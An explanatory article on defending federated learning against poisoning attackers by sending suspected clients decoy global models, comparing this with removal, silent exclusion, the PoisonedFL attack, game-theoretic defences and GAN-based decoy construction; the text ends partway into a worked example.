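# Deceiving poisoning attackers in federated learning: decoy models, decoy clients and wasted effort

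## What is a poisoning attack on federated learning, and what does it mean to deceive an attacker?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many participants, called clients, that keep their data to themselves. Clients may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a coordinating server. The server combines the results into a shared model, called the global model, and sends it back to the clients. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at WeBank.

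Because the data stay with the clients, the server cannot check what the clients do with them. In a poisoning attack, a client sends back a harmful update, which can corrupt the model for everyone. Most defences either limit the influence of harmful updates or expel the clients that send them. A few papers, most of them from 2025, propose misleading the attacker instead, for example by sending it a counterfeit global model (a decoy model), so that it spends its effort on something nobody uses. The idea comes from network security, where defenders have planted fake machines and files for decades.

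### One round of training

The name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging, come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model $w_t$, a long list of numbers (the model's parameters). It draws a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Each client $k$ in the draw starts from $w_t$, makes one or more training passes over its own $n_k$ examples, and returns a local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then replaces the global model with a weighted average:

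$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

The sum runs over the clients in the round, and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold, so a client with twice as much data counts twice as much. Since the weights add up to one, the same rule works on the changes that the clients made. If client $k$'s update is $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

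Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks often produces a useless model, so federated averaging depends on all clients starting from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues showed this with pairs of small networks trained to read handwritten digits. The average of two networks was far worse than either when they had started from different random values, but better than both when they had started from the same values. A defender who gives one client a different model therefore cannot count on a usable update from that client, whether it is hostile or honest.

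### How one update can shift the average

Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each, and one parameter of their shared model is currently 2.0. The nine honest clients send updates that average +0.1 for that parameter. The tenth client is hostile and wants the parameter to be 1.0.

| What the attacker sends | Its weight | New global value |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, an honest update | 1/10 | 2.10 |
| −1.0, the change it wants | 1/10 | 1.99 |
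| −10, the same change multiplied by ten | 1/10 | 1.09 |
| −1.0, with a claim to hold 900 examples | 1/2 | 1.55 |

The attacker's change barely offsets the honest ones if it is sent unscaled, but multiplying it by ten moves the parameter almost all the way to the attacker's target. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a model replacement attack, in which the attacker trains the model it wants and multiplies its update by $n/\eta$, where $n$ here is the number of participants and $\eta$ is the step size with which the server applies the average. A client usually knows neither number and has to estimate the factor by trial. In the example, the attacker misses its target by 0.09, which is the combined effect of the honest clients' updates. This effect shrinks as training converges.

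The last row of the table follows from the formula. The server never sees the data, so it can't check the $n_k$ that a client reports. Giving all clients equal weight, as Zhang and colleagues do in their experiments, stops a client from gaining influence by misreporting $n_k$ but doesn't prevent scaling.

### Kinds of poisoning

In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples, for instance by changing their labels, and then lets training run as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training process or with the update itself, for instance by reversing the update's sign, scaling it up or replacing it with random noise. Some attacks do both. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, judge that model poisoning is often more damaging, especially against systems that already have defences.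 It can also take less computation than data poisoning, because an attacker who sends random noise doesn't need to train at all.

Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse in general. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences. One of the attacks, sign reversal, lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 57.9% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A targeted attack aims to cause a particular error. In an experiment that Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe, two clients controlled by one attacker made the final model classify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. Clients that look separate but are controlled by a single attacker are called Sybil clients.

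A backdoor is a targeted attack that takes effect only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker on a road sign. The attacker adds the trigger to some of its training images and labels them with the answer it wants the model to give. The model behaves normally on everything else, so the attack is hard to notice from accuracy alone. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST tests, the simplest backdoor worked 73.3% of the time when the trigger was present, while average accuracy was 94.2%, less than a point below the figure without any attack.

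### What the attacker can see and control

Most of what an attacker learns about the system comes from the global model. Whenever the server selects one of the attacker's clients, the attacker receives the full model and can run it on any data. It can measure the model's accuracy, test its trigger and compare the model with the previous round's. Under plain averaging, the attacker can use that comparison to work out the other clients' combined contribution. In the second row of the table, for example, the parameter fell by 0.01. The attacker knows it contributed −0.1, so the other nine clients must have contributed a total of +0.09.

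The attacker does not normally see the updates of clients outside its control or know the rule by which the server combines them. Several published attacks assume access to such information. According to Zhang and colleagues, one family of attacks needs the mean and spread of the honest updates, which the attacker would have to obtain by eavesdropping, and another is designed to defeat a specific aggregation rule and relies on a guess when the rule is unknown. Results for such attacks apply to a better-informed attacker than most real systems would face.

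An attacker who controls more clients sees the model more often. McMahan and colleagues expected a phone to take part in only a few rounds a day. If the server draws a tenth of all clients each round, a single client receives the model in about one round in ten. An attacker with fifty Sybil clients will have at least one drawn in more than 99% of rounds.

The attacker controls everything on its own clients, including the data, the training settings, the update, the number of examples reported, and whether they respond. It does not control which clients the server selects, how the server combines their updates, or which model the server sends out. The attacker therefore judges its progress by a model that the defender supplies, and proposals for decoy models rely on this dependence. Attackers who adjust their method each round based on the results are probably the most exposed, and Zhang and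 colleagues list this kind of adjustment as an emerging technique.

### The usual defences

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result outlying updates can shift only a little. A simple example is the coordinate-wise median, for which the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter and picks the middle one. If nine honest updates lie between 0.06 and 0.14 and the attacker sends −10, the median stays within the honest range, and sending −1,000 would have no greater effect. The rule needs an honest majority, and it works well only if the honest clients roughly agree. For example, if four of ten clients are hostile and send −10, and the six honest updates are 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the median is halfway between the two middle values, at 0.07, which is not far from the honest average of 0.10. If the honest updates are instead −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.5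 and 0.8, their average is still 0.10, but the median is −0.45, so the model moves in the wrong direction even though both middle values came from honest clients.

The second case is common in practice because clients' data differ, as when one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly older people. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed across clients). In one of Zhang and colleagues' MNIST set-ups, accuracy under model poisoning with the median was 91.9% when all clients had similar data and 52.3% when they did not. Averaged over all their MNIST set-ups, it was 72.5%, against 62.4% for the plain mean. They conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data. The main exception in their results, FLTrust, held accuracy at 88.3% in the same non-IID set-up, but it needs a small clean dataset at the server to judge updates against, and not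 every operator has one.

The more aggressive approach is to detect and remove malicious updates. The server scores each update for signs of manipulation, discards the suspicious ones and may ban the clients that sent them. FLAME, for example, groups updates by direction, keeps the majority group, limits the size of the remaining updates and adds a little noise. FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are too similar over many rounds, as those of Sybil clients tend to be. Removal can work well. In Zhang and colleagues' data-poisoning tests on MNIST, most of which used backdoors, the attacks succeeded 76.7% of the time under plain averaging and 22.2% under FLAME. But non-IID data cause trouble here too. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that methods based on outliers may fail to tell natural variation from hostile behaviour, so the server may remove the hospital with unusual patients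 and miss a careful attacker whose updates stay within the normal range.

A client's update can reveal private data to the server. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model whose updates show exactly which words a user has typed. Secure aggregation protects clients by using cryptography to let the server learn only the combined update. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the updates are 0.1 and 0.3 and the secret number is 7.4, the server receives 7.5 and −7.1. It can't work out either update from these numbers, but they still add up to 0.4. Because the server can no longer sort or score individual updates, secure aggregation in its basic form rules out the median and most kinds of detection. The server also loses its best evidence about which clients deserve suspicion, and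 a defender needs that evidence to deceive anyone selectively.

### Deception in network security

Network defenders generally assume that some intruders will get in, and some defenders leave fake things for them to find. A honeypot is a fake system or service, and a honeytoken is a fake file, record or password. Ordinary users have no reason to touch either, so any contact is strong evidence of an intruder. Some defenders build a whole fake network and fill it with invented documents, accounts and browsing histories so that it looks used. MITRE (2021), an American non-profit that does security research for the government, calls this material "pocket litter".

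A tarpit wastes an intruder's time by accepting a connection and keeping it open while letting almost no data through. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, the receiving machine reports how much data it is ready to accept. A tarpit can keep reporting zero, so the intruder's program waits and checks again. Holding the connection open uses very few of the defender's resources, while a scanner that would otherwise have moved on within a second may hang for hours.

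For a long time, mainly well-funded security teams used such methods. On 16 September 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on them, a 22-page document titled "Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response". In *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026), the agency's Chris Butera recommends decoys as a cheap and reliable way to detect an intruder who already has access. According to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026), CISA defines a decoy as any system, account or data that looks legitimate but serves to distract adversaries, reveal their presence or help collect intelligence about them.

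The practical advice starts with simple decoys. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (Zorz, 2026) mentions fake administrator passwords, decoy folders on executives' desktops and a bogus spreadsheet on a shared drive, with "breadcrumbs" such as a saved connection to lead the intruder towards them. CISA groups its tactics under three goals from MITRE's Engage framework. MITRE's *Starter Kit Contents* lists these as exposing adversaries on the network, affecting their ability to operate, and eliciting intelligence about their methods. CISA treats elicitation as a later step because watching an intruder at work takes isolated equipment and skilled staff. Isolation is a general requirement for decoys. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in an entry reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, calls for measures to keep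 whatever the decoy attracts from infecting the real systems.

Official encouragement has not made deception standard practice. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026), a security practitioner sympathetic to deception, describes several earlier waves of enthusiasm that faded. Zeltser has not seen major frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require deception.

Much of the practice does not carry over directly to federated learning. A honeytoken works as an alarm because legitimate users leave it alone. In federated learning, every client, honest or hostile, receives a global model and trains on it, so training on a decoy model does not reveal an attacker. To send decoy models only to attackers, a server must first identify suspects with some detection method, and it will deceive honest clients whenever that method wrongly flags them. Decoy clients, which the defender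 runs and disguises as ordinary participants, are closer to honeypots because they might expose an attacker as well as mislead it.

### Three aims of a deceptive defence

A defender who deceives a poisoning attacker may want to give it a false belief, waste its effort or delay it. For example, the attacker might wrongly believe that the global model now contains a backdoor. Wasted effort is the computing, data and labour that the attacker uses on work that cannot affect the global model. Delay is the extra time before an attack succeeds, whether or not the attacker is busy in the meantime. In Engage's terms, wasted effort and delay both fall under "affect", and a false belief is a common way to cause either.

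A defence can achieve one of these aims and miss the others. Suppose an attacker expects to need fifty rounds to plant a backdoor. If its trigger works on a decoy model in the fifth round, it may conclude that it has succeeded and stop. The defence has then deceived the attacker but saved it forty-five rounds of work. A tarpit delays an automatic scanner without deceiving it, because the scanner has no beliefs. Moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing the system's configuration so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, can delay an attacker who understands what is happening.

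Wasting an attacker's effort does not necessarily delay the attack if the attacker has several clients. Forty-nine Sybil clients may use a lot of computing to train on decoys while a fiftieth, which the server does not suspect, poisons the real model on schedule. A client that sends random noise does no training, so deceiving it wastes almost no effort, however long the deception lasts.

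## Why mislead a malicious client instead of removing or ignoring it?

Masse, Benslimane and colleagues (2025), in *Deception-Based Defense Against Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, write that existing defences mostly remove malicious clients. They argue that attackers who are removed learn that the server has detected them, so they can adapt and strengthen their attacks, and the defender loses some control over the system. They also argue that detection errors will lead the server to remove honest clients, which is a problem because federated learning needs many participants. They propose sending the attacker a decoy model instead.

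According to Avignon University's *[Thesis defence] 16/12/2025* (2025), a notice summarising Masse's doctoral thesis, the usual defences often neglect the imbalance of information between attackers and defenders. The thesis proposes a decoy model that misleads the attacker about how well the attack is working, to make the attacker less persistent and waste its resources.

### How much of a problem is removal?

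Wrongful removals add up if they are permanent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags each honest client in 1% of the rounds it joins, independently each time. Once each client has joined 100 rounds, a server that removes every flagged client will have lost about 63% of its honest participants. Real errors tend to fall repeatedly on clients with unusual data. The server would then lose fewer clients, but also data that few others can supply.

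However, Masse and colleagues probably overstate how common removal is. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) tested an attack against eight leading defences, and only one, FLDetector, sets out to identify malicious clients. Six are forms of robust aggregation. Multi-Krum, for example, combines only the updates that lie closest to their neighbours. This is silent exclusion: the server gives a suspect's update no weight, but the client stays in the system and can still receive the genuine global model.

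### What the attacker sees in the next round

In the example from the first section, one parameter of the global model is 2.0, nine honest clients send updates that average +0.1, and the attacker sends −10. Plain averaging would change the parameter to 1.09. If the server leaves out the attacker's update, the new value is 2.10.

| Response | What the suspect receives | What the attacker can infer |
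|---|---|---|
| Removal | No further models | The server has detected this client |
| Silent exclusion | The genuine model, with the value 2.10 | The update had no effect, for an unknown reason |
| Deception | A decoy model, with a value such as 1.09 | The attack is working |

When the server removes a client, it discards the client's update and stops selecting it. If the server sends a refusal, the attacker knows at once. If it sends no refusal, an attacker with a single client may need some time to be sure of the removal. When the server draws a tenth of all clients each round, an ordinary client has a 35% chance of going ten rounds without being drawn, and the chance falls below 1% only after 44 rounds. An attacker with fifty Sybil clients finds out much sooner if the server removes them all, because an ordinary draw would almost always include at least one of them. Unlike silent exclusion,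 removal also stops the client from receiving a model on which to measure its progress. The attacker can regain that access by registering a new client, for whatever a new identity costs.

With silent exclusion, the attacker receives the value 2.10 and can compare it with what it expected. Under plain averaging, its update would have lowered the parameter by 1.0, so to reach 2.10 the other nine clients would have had to raise it by 1.1, about twelve times their usual contribution. The attacker can make the same comparison for every parameter, and it will soon conclude that its update did not count. It can't tell why, because a median would have produced much the same result without the server singling out any client. To find out more, the attacker can vary what its clients send and watch which changes show up in the global model.

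With deception, the server calculates the genuine value of 2.10 for the honest clients and sends the suspect a decoy. A decoy of 1.09 would match what the attacker expects from a successful attack. Each later decoy must then fit both the earlier ones and the attacker's new updates.

### What deception has to add

The main objection to deception is that silent exclusion protects the model just as well, because the genuine parameter is 2.10 under all three responses. Silent exclusion also requires no announcement and no decoy, and it handles mistakes at least as well. A hospital excluded by mistake still receives the genuine model, and the server can start counting its updates again at any time, whereas a hospital deceived by mistake would receive a counterfeit one.

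Silent exclusion also wastes all the work of an attacker who keeps training and sending updates that the server ignores. Deception wastes more only if the attacker would otherwise have stopped or switched to a more effective method.

Advocates of deception can reply that an attacker can detect silent exclusion, because it can see from the genuine global model that its updates had no effect. The attacker can then make its updates smaller until they pass the filter, switch to another method or bring in new clients. A convincing decoy would keep the attacker from learning that its updates had failed.

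How useful a misleading reply is depends on how the server excludes clients, whether attackers use feedback at all, and whether feedback makes their attacks more effective. Multi-Krum selects updates anew in each round, so an attacker who learns to send less conspicuous updates can regain its influence. If the server has instead marked a client as hostile, it ignores everything that client sends, and learning this helps the attacker only in managing its other clients.

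### An attack that checks its own progress

PoisonedFL, an attack developed by Xie and colleagues, is a useful test because its attacker knows very little. The attacker adds fake clients, which it could simulate on a laptop, and sees only the global models that the server sends them. It has no access to the honest clients' data or updates and does not know which defence the server uses. It aims to make the model useless.

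Xie and colleagues noticed that earlier attacks partly cancel their own effect, because they often push a parameter one way in one round and the opposite way in the next. They ran two of these attacks on MNIST against the trimmed mean, a rule that discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging. Over roughly the last 1,500 rounds, one attack reversed its direction on more than 35% of the parameters from each round to the next, and the other on more than 40%.

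In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down before the attack starts, and all its clients follow that choice in every round. A defence may let through only a small part of each push, but these parts add up over hundreds of rounds, and a model moved far enough in a random direction performs little better than guessing.

The direction is therefore a fixed plan, but the size of the push depends on feedback. From the last two global models, the attacker estimates what honest updates look like, so that its own can resemble them. It also scales its updates to the distance that the global model has just moved. Finally, it checks whether the attack is working by counting the parameters that have moved in its chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the server has filtered out all its updates, each of the $d$ parameters is as likely to have moved with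 the plan as against it, and the number of matches $X$ follows the distribution of heads in $d$ coin tosses:

$$X \sim \mathrm{Bin}(d, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

When $X$ is not clearly above half, the attacker concludes that its updates are not getting through and makes them smaller. The test is very sensitive because models have many parameters. With a million parameters and the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues used, about 501,200 matches (50.12%) are enough for the attacker to conclude that its updates are getting through. An attacker who runs this test will quickly notice silent exclusion.

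The main experiments used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, and the server selected a tenth of them each round. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL on five datasets against the eight defences and plain averaging. It raised the error rate by between 15.84 and 90.67 percentage points, and in 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the final model was close to random guessing or worse. On MNIST with Multi-Krum, the error rate rose from 2.13% to 75.28%, while none of seven earlier attacks pushed it above 6.80%. With FLTrust, which had held up well on non-IID data in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the error rate rose from 3.43% to 88.65%.

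In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Xie and colleagues scaled the malicious updates by a fixed factor of 100,000 instead of adjusting their size using feedback. Against the median, the trimmed mean and a rule that shortens overlong updates, the attack worked about as well as before. Against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which reject whole updates, the version with feedback did much better. Silent exclusion also works by rejecting whole updates, so this result supports the reply in that case. The comparison somewhat favours the version with feedback, though, because such a large factor makes an update very easy to reject. An attacker who guessed a moderate size and never adjusted it might also have got through.

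A decoy could plausibly exploit this dependence, although Xie and colleagues did not test one. If the server sent every fake client a decoy that moved in the attacker's chosen direction, the attacker's check would come out positive. The attacker would then have no reason to shrink its updates, and Multi-Krum would keep rejecting them. The decoy would not help a server that uses the median, because oversized updates do as much damage there as adjusted ones.

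The server would first have to recognise the fake clients, and attackers can adapt to detection as well. Xie and colleagues built a detector that looks for clients whose updates keep the same direction from round to round. It identified the fake clients accurately until the attacker reversed a random 8% or so of the directions in each update. Detection accuracy then fell to zero, and the attack still ruined the model. This supports Masse and colleagues' view that attackers can adapt, but the change came from researchers who knew how the detector worked, not from an attacker who had learned from being removed.

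### Poisoning as a game

Other research includes the attacker's view of the global model in a mathematical description of the conflict. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) treat poisoning as a Bayesian Stackelberg Markov game. "Stackelberg" means that the server commits to a strategy first and the attacker chooses the best response to it. "Markov" means that play goes through a series of states, here the successive global models, and that each new state depends on the current one and on what both players do. "Bayesian" means that the server does not know which type of attacker it faces and has only a probability for each type.

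Let $\theta$ be the server's strategy, $\phi$ the attacker's strategy and $\xi$ the attacker's type, which the server believes to follow the distribution $Q$. The total rewards of the server and the attacker over all rounds are $J_D$ and $J_A$. The server's reward is higher when the model makes smaller errors, and the attacker's is higher when it comes closer to its own goal. The server then looks for

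$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\big[J_D(\theta, \phi^*_\xi, \xi)\big], \qquad \phi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_{\phi} J_A(\theta, \phi, \xi)$$

The server looks for the strategy that does best on average when each type of attacker responds as well as it can. In Pan and colleagues' version, the attacker observes the current global model and knows which of the selected clients it controls, but the server doesn't know which clients are hostile. Li and colleagues distinguish a non-adaptive attacker, who follows a fixed strategy whatever happens in training, from an adaptive one, whose action depends on the current global model.

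The solution above uses the same strategy throughout training, even though the attacker's behaviour gradually reveals its type. Li and colleagues therefore look for a strategy that the server can quickly adjust, which is the "meta" part of the method. The server first trains the strategy against many simulated attacks, then adjusts it during a limited number of real rounds (50 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10). In each round it sets how far to shorten the updates, how many extreme values to trim and how strongly to clean the resulting model of backdoors. On MNIST under one untargeted attack, accuracy was 89.5% with both stages, compared with 61.3% with simulated training alone and 41.3% with adjustment alone.

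The main comparison used 100 clients and 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The server held 200 genuine images and generated more from them for its simulation. In one test, some clients tried to degrade the model while others planted a backdoor. A version of the new method trained only on non-adaptive attacks kept accuracy at 69.5%, compared with 70.8% for plain averaging without an attack. The backdoor worked 0.25% of the time. FLTrust kept similar accuracy, but the backdoor always worked. FLTrust with a hand-tuned cleaning step came close to the new method, with 68.2% accuracy and 2.7% backdoor success. This combination failed against a different pair of attacks, with 84.2% backdoor success compared with 21.4% for the new method.

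Li and colleagues also tested an adaptive backdoor attacker that had learned its strategy by trial and error. The table shows how often each backdoor worked on MNIST after 250 rounds. Krum is related to Multi-Krum, and CRFL limits the size of the model's parameters and adds noise.

| Backdoor attack | Krum | CRFL | Full meta-Stackelberg method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, non-adaptive | 82.6% | 42.5% | 0.9% |
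| Trigger split among several clients, non-adaptive | 43.9% | 21.5% | 22.6% |
| Learned, adaptive | 99.0% | 89.9% | 21.0% |

The adaptive attack was the most successful against both fixed defences. This suggests that adaptive attackers are more dangerous, but it does not show how much feedback contributes. In other experiments in the paper, the learned attackers trained before the first round against the defence they were about to face. If the same is true here, their advantage may come from knowing the defence rather than from watching the model. The adaptive attackers in this game also respond only to the current model, so they would not notice if they were silently excluded. The attacker in PoisonedFL, by contrast, compares the current model with earlier ones to see whether its last update counted.

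This game has no decoys, since every selected client receives the true current model. Attackers can still be misled, because the server sends out the cleaned model only at the end of training or when a client leaves. An attacker who tests its trigger during training may therefore see a backdoor that will be gone from the final model. This works somewhat like a decoy and doesn't require the server to identify malicious clients, but it would not fool an attacker who expects the cleaning step.

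### Which attackers could a decoy mislead?

A decoy can mislead an attacker only if what the attacker sees would change what it does next. Almost every attacker uses the global model, but many use it only as a starting point for training. For example, a client that trains on mislabelled images takes whatever model it receives and never checks whether its attack in the previous round succeeded.

| Attacker | What it uses the global model for | What a decoy could add to silent exclusion |
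|---|---|---|
| Sends random noise or reversed updates | Nothing, or a starting point | Nothing |
| Trains on poisoned data until the end | A starting point | Nothing |
| Pushes the model towards a target chosen in advance | Measuring the distance to the target | Nothing |
| PoisonedFL | Setting the size of its updates | Keeping the updates large enough for a filter to reject |
| Learned strategy that reads the current model | Choosing each action | Poor choices, which matter only if they also guide clients that the server does not suspect |
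| Person who checks the results and revises the plan | Deciding whether to stop, change method or add clients | A false belief about success |

Robust aggregation already stops many attackers who follow a fixed plan. When Xie and colleagues tested random updates and an attack that pushes the model towards a random target on MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME kept the error rate below 3.5%. But the random-target attack raised the error rate on CIFAR-10 to 90% when the server's only defence was to scale down updates that were too large. An attacker can do great damage without using feedback, and misleading such an attacker would not help.

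The argument for deception is strongest when attackers are people who watch their results and change their plans, but there is the least evidence about these attackers. Xie et al. and Li et al. tested only automated attacks. A person whose attack fails might try harder, as Masse et al. expect, or might give up. If the person would give up, the genuine model would end the attack sooner than a decoy that seemed to show progress. Whether a decoy makes attackers less persistent, as the thesis intends, also depends on whether they stop once they believe they have succeeded or continue in order to do more damage.

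## How does a decoy global model work, and what did its tests find?

A server that uses decoys must maintain two global models, the genuine one and a counterfeit for the clients it suspects. The idea comes mainly from Grace Colette Tessa Masse, Abderrahim Benslimane, Vianney Kengne Tchendji, Ahmed Hemida Anwar and their co-authors. They presented their first paper in June 2025 at the International Conference on Communications (ICC). *Deception-Based Defense of Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Masse, Benslimane and colleagues, 2025), an article in IEEE Access, considers attacks that disrupt convergence and attacks that manipulate predictions. Masse's doctoral thesis, *Cyber deception and resilience with distributed machine learning*, covers a detector and two deception systems. Avignon University scheduled its defence for 16 December 2025.

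The ICC paper's abstract and the university's summary of the thesis report that the defence worked in experiments but give no figures. The journal article's library catalogue entry introduces the problem but stops before the method and results. These descriptions name the main parts of the design but don't explain how several of them work.

### From a suspicious update to a decoy

The defence has five steps:

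1. The server scores the update that each client sends.
2. It flags the clients whose scores suggest an attack.
3. It builds a counterfeit global model.
4. It sends the counterfeit to the flagged clients and the genuine model to everyone else.
5. It leaves the flagged clients' updates out of the genuine model.

The thesis summary groups these steps into detection and deception. The detector analyses the clients' updates and assesses how reliable each client is, though the summary doesn't name the method. The deception systems use the harmful updates the server has observed to "lure attackers into simulated environments". According to the summary, attacks on the decoy have almost no effect on the real system, which implies the fifth step.

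If all clients have equal weight and $H_t$ is the set of unflagged clients in round $t$, the genuine model changes as follows:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{|H_t|}\sum_{k \in H_t} \Delta_k$$

Flagged clients receive a separate decoy model, $v_{t+1}$. The formula for the genuine model, $w$, does not include $v$, so flagged clients' changes to the decoy cannot affect the genuine model.

The server can leave out a suspicious update in the round it arrives, but it can't send that client a decoy until it next selects the client. By then the attacker has at least one genuine model, so the first decoy has to look like a plausible successor to it. The server must also keep a record of suspicious clients between rounds. Multi-Krum, which makes a fresh choice of updates to combine in each round, would need an extra rule for deciding when a client had failed often enough to receive a decoy.

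Like most detectors, this one has to inspect individual updates, so it would not work with secure aggregation in its basic form.

### Generative adversarial networks

Masse and colleagues build the decoy with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to produce artificial data that resemble real examples, and tested them on handwritten digits, faces and small colour photographs.

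One network, the generator, turns random numbers $z$ into an artificial example $G(z)$. The other, the discriminator, takes a real or artificial example $x$ and estimates the probability $D(x)$ that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Each side improves in response to the other until the police can no longer tell forged money from real.

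The two networks compete over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D, G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real examples, $p_z$ is the distribution of the random inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real examples a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives artificial examples a low probability of being real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it.

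For example, suppose the discriminator returns 0.9 for every real example and 0.2 for every artificial one. Then $V = \log 0.9 + \log 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the generator improves until its examples score 0.6, $V$ falls to about −1.02. If the discriminator can only return 0.5 for every example, $V$ is $-\log 4$, or about −1.39.

That last value is the best the generator can do against an ideal discriminator. To see why, take an example that has density $a$ among the real examples and $b$ among the artificial ones. If the discriminator returns $y$ for it, the example contributes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ to $V$, which is highest when $y = a/(a+b)$. The ideal discriminator is therefore

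$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of the generator's output. It returns 0.75 for an example that is three times as common among real examples as among artificial ones. Putting this formula back into $V$ gives

$$\max_D V(D, G) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot \mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best by reproducing the distribution of real examples exactly.

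In practice, training alternates between the two networks. In each cycle the discriminator takes one or more small steps to raise $V$, and then the generator takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step per cycle. They also changed the generator's goal. A new generator's examples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ then barely changes when the generator improves. Training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead leads to the same final solution but gives a stronger signal early on. When the discriminator returns 0.01, the signal passing back through its final step is about a hundred times stronger.

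The proof that the generator learns the right distribution assumes that training can adjust the distribution directly. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that real training adjusts the parameters of neural networks instead, so the proof does not apply. One known failure is collapse, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same output. A collapsed generator might give an attacker nearly the same decoy every round, however much the attacker's updates changed.

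### Generating a model instead of an image

In Masse and colleagues' defence, the generator produces a counterfeit global model and the discriminator assesses its authenticity. The generator's output is therefore a complete neural network, which is much larger than the images in the original experiments. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, whereas a small network that classifies such digits with one hidden layer of 200 units has 159,010 parameters.

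The parameters also have to work together, because a model can fail even if each parameter's value is believable on its own. A model that works may still look wrong next to the previous one. For example, reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its answers, but it moves most of its parameters to different positions. An attacker who compared such a decoy with the last genuine model would see that almost every value had changed sharply. The generator therefore has to produce decoys that are close to the genuine model the attacker already has.

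GANs usually train on thousands of real examples, but the server produces only one global model per round. The ICC abstract does not specify which examples the discriminator treats as genuine. The table lists some possibilities.

| What the GAN learns from | How much of it the server has | Likely effect on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier global models | One per round, each very similar to the last | The generator may do little more than copy past models |
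| Models returned by trusted clients | One per client per round | More variety, but each model reflects one client's data |
| Real images or other training data | None, unless the server has its own dataset | The generator makes artificial data, and the server trains a decoy on them |

The abstract's wording fits the first two options better, because it describes the generator's output as a model. Other defences use a GAN to make data. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the server trains a GAN using only the global model, so it needs no outside dataset. The server then uses the artificial data to check clients' updates for attacks, and no client receives a counterfeit model.

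### Should the decoy copy the genuine model?

According to the thesis summary, the decoy "faithfully replicates the behaviour of the real model" while misleading the attacker about whether the attack succeeded. These aims conflict if the attacker checks its results. Suppose the attacker tries to plant a backdoor and the server keeps it out of the real model. A faithful copy will not contain the backdoor either, so the attacker will test its trigger and find that the attack failed, just as it would if the server had silently excluded the attacker.

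To mislead this attacker, the decoy has to resemble the model the server would have produced if the attack had worked. It should be as accurate as the genuine model on ordinary images and give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. The deception systems in the thesis use the attackers' own updates, which could supply this behaviour.

An ordinary GAN is not set up for this task, because its objective rewards the generator for imitating genuine models in general. A decoy has to fit what one attacker knows. If $c$ stands for the models that the attacker has received and the updates that it has sent, the generator should match

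$$p(w \mid c,\ \text{the server has accepted the attacker's updates})$$

A discriminator that receives only the finished model cannot check this. It would also need $c$ and examples of models that an attacker has successfully poisoned. The server could produce such examples by simulating attacks, as Li and colleagues' server does when it prepares its strategy. The ICC abstract and the thesis summary do not mention whether the discriminator has this information.

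### Two rounds with ten clients

The server could also build a decoy without a GAN by keeping a second running average that includes every client's update, including the suspects'.

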